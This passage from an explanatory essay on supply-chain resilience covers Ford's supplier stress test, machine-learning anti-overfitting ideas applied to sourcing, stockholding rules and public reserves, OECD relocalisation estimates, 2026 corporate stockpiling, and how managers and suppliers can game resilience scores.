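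These savings depend on suppliers failing independently. If five of the 20 suppliers are on the same flood plain, one flood can close all five when the plan allows for only three closures. The planner can treat such a group as a single risk, but only after identifying it. The sacrifice required also varies a great deal between systems. The risk-averse forest planner gave up less than 2% of the yield, but a firm may not have a workshop that can make whichever part is missing.

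### Stress tests at Ford

Whatever its goal, a firm has to know which supplier closures would stop production. It can find out with a stress test, which removes suppliers from a model of the supply chain, including suppliers that have never failed. David Simchi-Levi of MIT developed one with Ford over three years. Ford had about 1,400 direct suppliers with 4,400 factories between them, and its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of all these sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the end.

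*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes two measures. A site's time-to-recover is how long it would take to return to full operation after a disruption. Its time-to-survive is how long the whole system could maintain full output if that site stopped. The firm is exposed when a site's time-to-recover is longer than its time-to-survive. For the factory with two days of stock and a supplier that closes for six weeks, the gap is 28 working days.

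The program simulates closing one site at a time for its full recovery time, then works out the firm's best response, which can include reassigning stock, switching to other suppliers and stopping production of some products. Suppose a plant makes 100 each of two cars a week, with profits of $3,000 and $1,000 per car, and both need a part whose supplier will be closed for six weeks. The plant has 600 of these parts. If it keeps making both cars, the parts run out after three weeks, which is its time-to-survive, and it loses $1.2 million in profit. If it uses every part for the more profitable car, it loses $600,000, and the program records this smaller loss.

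Ford's test covered 4,534 sites. Closing any one of 2,773 of them (61%) would not have reduced vehicle production, while at 408 sites the loss would have been very high. The amount Ford spent at a site did not indicate how much harm its closure would do. MIT News reports that about 2% of the supplier firms could have caused very large losses of profit, and that all of these supplied relatively cheap parts, such as a low-cost sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention. The test showed that about 1,500 more sites warranted a larger share of Ford's risk-management effort, and that more than 400 others Ford had been monitoring posed little risk.

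This is strong evidence that spending is a poor proxy for exposure, at least at Ford. It is weaker evidence that the test reduces losses, because the study reports how Ford shifted its attention, not the cost of later disruptions. Several of the researchers worked for Ford.

Even after a firm finds a dangerous supplier, the problem can be hard to fix. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that extra stock may conflict with a firm's lean strategy, and that a customer who spends little with a supplier can't easily insist on a second factory. There may also be few other makers. They suggest redesigning products around standard parts, so that the firm buys more from each supplier and has more influence over it. That would also counteract the over-specialisation in Ferrari and Pesaresi's model, though a standard part may be less useful in each product.

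After the test, the firm still has to estimate how likely each closure is. If two sites would each cause a loss of 240 when closed, but one closes on average every 25 years and the other every 1,000, their average yearly losses are 9.6 and 0.24. A buffer that costs 6 a year is worth buying only for the first, unless the firm is very averse to risk.

The basic test is limited in practice because it closes one site at a time. The program can handle several closures at once, but 4,534 sites make over 10 million pairs, so someone has to decide which combinations to try. The firm also can't just add up the separate losses because, as Baudin (2020) points out, losing two suppliers for the same product stops production no more than losing one. Baudin also notes that an analysis of failed deliveries doesn't cover a general shutdown like that of 2020, when a plant wasn't using its parts and so didn't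 run out of them.

### Which machine-learning remedies carry over

Sohl-Dickstein proposes that societies borrow the methods that prevent overfitting in machine learning. The first is to make training examples resemble the conditions the system will face. A stress test does this for a firm by including closures that don't appear in its records. The others are penalties, noise, early stopping and limits on capacity. Sohl-Dickstein offers them all as ideas to try, with examples from tax, elections and email but none from supply chains.

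In machine learning, developers often add a penalty that grows with the square of each parameter, which discourages extreme solutions. A buyer could likewise add a penalty for relying on one supplier. Suppose one supplier charges 100 and another 101, and the buyer places a share *x* of its orders with the cheaper one. On price alone, *x* should be 1. With a penalty of *k*(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²), the best share is

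*x* = 1/2 + 1/(4*k*)

as long as *k* is at least 1/2. With *k* = 1, the cheaper supplier gets 75% of the orders and the average price rises from 100 to 100.25. For a quarter of one per cent, the firm keeps a second supplier in business with it.

A penalty can work for supply chains too, but it has to penalise the right thing. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that almost any penalty on complexity would help. In a supply chain, though, the simplest arrangement is often one supplier per part, so penalising complexity could remove the alternatives that protect the firm. A penalty on concentration avoids this, but it would reward a buyer for using two suppliers even if both were beside the same river and could flood together.

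Noise works in machine learning because a model can't fit details that keep changing. A firm can add random closures to the simulations it uses for planning, but they must be as severe as the shocks it wants to survive. If simulated deliveries were only a day early or late, the firm would hold a few more days of stock, not six weeks. A firm can also randomise some of its real decisions. If it gives a random 5% of orders to a second supplier that charges 1% more, its average price rises by 0.05%. It learns regularly whether that supplier can deliver those orders, but not whether the supplier could suddenly make 20 times as much.

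With early stopping, developers watch a model's loss on separate data and end training once that loss starts to rise. A firm could similarly cut stock one week at a time and stop when late deliveries increase. This works for ordinary variation, but late deliveries don't predict a rare closure. For closures, the firm can use a stress test. If a supplier would need six weeks to recover, the firm stops cutting when its time-to-survive, the time it could keep meeting demand without that supplier, falls to six weeks.

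Limiting a model's capacity keeps it too simple to fit the noise in its data. The closest equivalent for a firm is a rule that managers can't override, such as a minimum stock level or a maximum share of purchases from any one supplier. Such a rule doesn't require estimating the probability of a disruption, and it works even if managers have reason to cut stock or suppliers. But it can become outdated. A six-week minimum stock wastes money once a supplier can recover from a disruption in two weeks, and is too small once a supplier needs ten.

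Penalties and fixed limits can work on their own, but noise and early stopping help against rare shocks only if someone has already imagined the shock. None of these remedies makes the firm consider losses that fall on its customers.

### Changing who pays for a stoppage

When customers also lose 20 for each uncovered week, holding six weeks of stock would lower the combined cost from 9.6 a year to 6, but the factory still prefers to hold none. It would break even on the stock if each uncovered week cost it 25, so customers could change its choice with a contract penalty of just over 5 a week. But a factory bankrupted by a long closure can't pay the penalty, and thousands of small customers may be unable to negotiate one.

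Kancs models the same problem along a supply chain. When each firm minimises its own cost, all of them may buy from the cheapest location, and a shock there stops the entire chain. A planner who chose suppliers for everyone would spread purchases across locations so that some suppliers always survived. Firms would then pay more in normal times, and Kancs concludes that governments may need to offer them financial incentives. The model illustrates the problem, but a government would still need to know which suppliers to pay for.

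The factory would need a subsidy of at least 1.2 a year to hold six weeks of stock, and its customers would gain 4.8. If half the firms that receive the subsidy would have held the stock anyway, the government pays 2.4 for each additional buffer. A subsidy for a second supplier could also go to firms that would have had one anyway, and the second supplier might close in the same storm as the first.

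A legal requirement to hold stock puts the cost on the firm and its buyers instead. It also applies to firms whose customers lose nothing in a stoppage. In this example the rule saves 3.6 a year where customers are exposed and wastes 1.2 where they aren't, so if one factory in four has exposed customers, it saves nothing overall. The rule must also let firms use the stock in a crisis, because a factory that must have six weeks of parts on hand every day can't use any of them when its supplier closes.

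The American defence department is developing a requirement of this kind, according to *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026). Every major base in the continental United States would have to keep essential operations going for at least 90 days without outside supplies, and the most critical items would need at least two approved sources. A base has a stronger reason than most factories to pay for this, because an enemy may choose to attack when supplies are lowest.

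Governments can also hold reserves themselves. In 2025 about 20 million barrels of oil a day, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, passed through the Strait of Hormuz. China had built up record oil reserves before the war with Iran. Occhino reports that these reserves let China cut imports from more than 11.5 million barrels a day to under 7 million by June 2026, which helped push the price of crude below $70 in early July. Countries that had paid nothing towards China's reserves benefited from the lower price. Some of this relief may be temporary, because analysts expected the price to climb back towards $90 once China resumed heavy buying.

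A reserve that could replace 4.5 million barrels a day for 90 days would need about 400 million barrels, which would cost $28 billion at $70 each. Public reserves can also displace private buffers. Suppose a factory holds six weeks of parts because each week of a closure that its stock doesn't cover would cost it 40. If the government then promises to supply half of whatever the factory lacks, each uncovered week costs the factory only 20, and it drops its buffer. The public reserve's three weeks of parts then replace the factory's six. The government could prevent this by charging the factory more than 5 for each week of help.

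### Bringing production home

Some governments respond to shortages by trying to move production inside their own borders. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, modelled the effects in its 2025 *Supply Chain Resilience Review*. It estimated that relocalising supply could reduce world trade by more than 18% and world GDP by more than 5%, with losses of between 3.2% and 13.1% of GDP for individual member countries. Relocalising would also make GDP less stable in over half of the economies in the study.

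According to the OECD's figures, the policies would cut world output by more than twice the percentage that the United States lost in 2020. The loss would last as long as the policies did, and the protection they provide often doesn't work.

An earlier OECD paper, *Efficiency and risks in global value chains in the context of COVID‑19*, gives the reason. In its simulations, relocalised economies were less exposed to foreign shocks but also less able to use trade to cushion any shock, and the second effect was usually larger. Van Tongeren (2020), of the OECD's trade directorate, explains that with fewer foreign suppliers and customers, the home market has to absorb more of each shock, so prices and production swing more widely. Likewise, a country that doesn't trade has to absorb all the variation in its own harvests. After relocalisation, domestic producers still import some of their materials,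 so they remain partly exposed to foreign shocks.

The simulations are good evidence against moving production home across the board, but weaker evidence about targeted measures, such as paying for one more infant-formula plant. They also measure the stability of GDP, which would barely change if a country ran out of a cheap but essential medicine. And although over half of the economies became less stable, many may not have, so a government can't assume that its own economy would.

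The OECD would rather countries found more foreign suppliers, such as India for medicines and Africa and Latin America for minerals. It reports that the number of products countries buy from few suppliers was 50% higher in the early 2020s than in the late 1990s, though almost all of the increase was outside its member countries. A wider choice of suppliers should help if firms can switch quickly, but each firm may not need several at once, since French importers that already had several did no measurably better in 2020.

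### The stockpiling of 2026

Many firms built buffers in 2026 without any new rule or subsidy. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells advice on resilience, commissioned a survey of 700 people working in supply chains and related jobs and 703 workers in industries such as food and pharmaceuticals. According to BSI's *Higher prices and reduced choice ahead as supply chain shocks continue* (2026), 80% said in August that their businesses were stockpiling or about to. Occhino and MHL News' *36% of Companies to Hike Prices Due to Supply Chain Disruption* gives 81%, which appears to come from BSI's separate American results.

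The survey probably overstates the change, because it combines firms that had built stock with firms that only planned to, and doesn't show how much they held. But a broader index also rose. EME Outlook's *Stockpiling Reaches Three-Year High as Manufacturers Brace for Supply Chain Disruption* reports that stockpiling in May was at its highest for three years, based on monthly data from about 27,000 businesses.

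The Swiss packaging maker SIG's inventory grew by about €80 million in the first half of 2026, partly on purpose, and its free cash flow was minus €32 million. If inventory had stayed level and nothing else had changed, free cash flow would have been about €48 million. Holding the extra inventory also costs money every year. If interest, storage and waste came to 15% of its value, for example, the cost would be €12 million a year.

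SIG's adjusted operating margin nevertheless rose from 14.8% to 15.6%. Higher prices helped, and unused materials don't count against profit. A manager whose bonus depends on profit margin could therefore build this buffer with little effect on the bonus, while one whose bonus depends on cash flow would see it shrink immediately. Cash-flow targets are common in executive pay, so many managers have a reason to reduce stock again once the danger seems to have passed.

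Building a buffer during a crisis also makes the crisis worse for others. A firm that raises its stock from two weeks' supply to six over eight weeks has to order 12 weeks' worth of parts in that time, 50% more than usual. If most of a supplier's customers do this together, they can cause a shortage even if the supplier never stops producing. The index showed signs of this in North America, where stockpiling and stronger purchasing put suppliers' capacity under more pressure in May than at any time since August 2022. A firm that builds stock in quiet years avoids this problem but has to justify the cost when there is no crisis.

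It isn't clear whether the new buffers will last. SIG's finance chief said in July that the company might run its stock down by the end of the year or keep it, depending on how volatile markets were. Toyota kept its chip stocks for about ten years after the 2011 earthquake, but at least some firms went back to running lean after the pandemic. The supply-chain software company RELEX commissioned a January 2026 survey of 514 business leaders, Just Style reports. Food Logistics' *Inflation Remains Dominant Operational Strain for Supply Chain Leaders* reports that 28% were increasing stock or building strategic stockpiles, while 27% were returning to leaner operation to control costs. In a March survey by KPMG (2026), more firms put efficiency and cost reduction among their top priorities (47%) than risk and resilience (40%).

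Toyota's buffer may have lasted because removing it would have required changing the company's agreements with suppliers, whereas SIG could run its stock down just by ordering less.

### When a resilience score becomes the target

A firm that wants to preserve its buffers may measure resilience and reward managers for it. A natural measure is time-to-survive, which is how long the system could last without a given site, but Simchi-Levi and colleagues also recommend using it to save money. If time-to-survive is much longer than the site needs to recover, they treat the extra stock as potential waste that the firm may cut.

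Whether that is safe depends on the estimate of recovery time, which often comes from the supplier. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may be too optimistic. Suppose a supplier estimates three weeks, the true time is six, and the factory holds six weeks of parts. The score counts three of those weeks as waste, so a manager removes them and saves 3 a year. The factory still passes its own test, but if the supplier closes, the factory goes three weeks without parts and, at 40 a week, loses 120. Suppliers also have a reason to report a short recovery time once they know that a long one could lose them orders, as Kraft Heinz's buyers had a reason to report savings.

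Other resilience measures have similar gaps. A firm can meet a two-supplier rule with suppliers that both depend on the same chemical plant. A base with 90 days of fuel and food could still stop operating on the second day for lack of a generator part. The French count of products at risk had this problem because it combined all of a firm's stocks. If a score is an average across parts, a manager can raise it most cheaply by adding more of whatever costs least to store, which leaves the part that runs out first as scarce as before.

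A score based on the scarcest part would be better, and so would recovery times checked by someone other than the supplier. Firms could also use noise, by testing parts at random so that managers can't predict which will be tested. On a random day, the firm withholds one part's delivery, so the plant has to run on its reserve. If the reserve is missing or unusable, the firm discovers this by losing a day's output, which costs 8 in the stoppage example, rather than during a six-week closure that costs 240.
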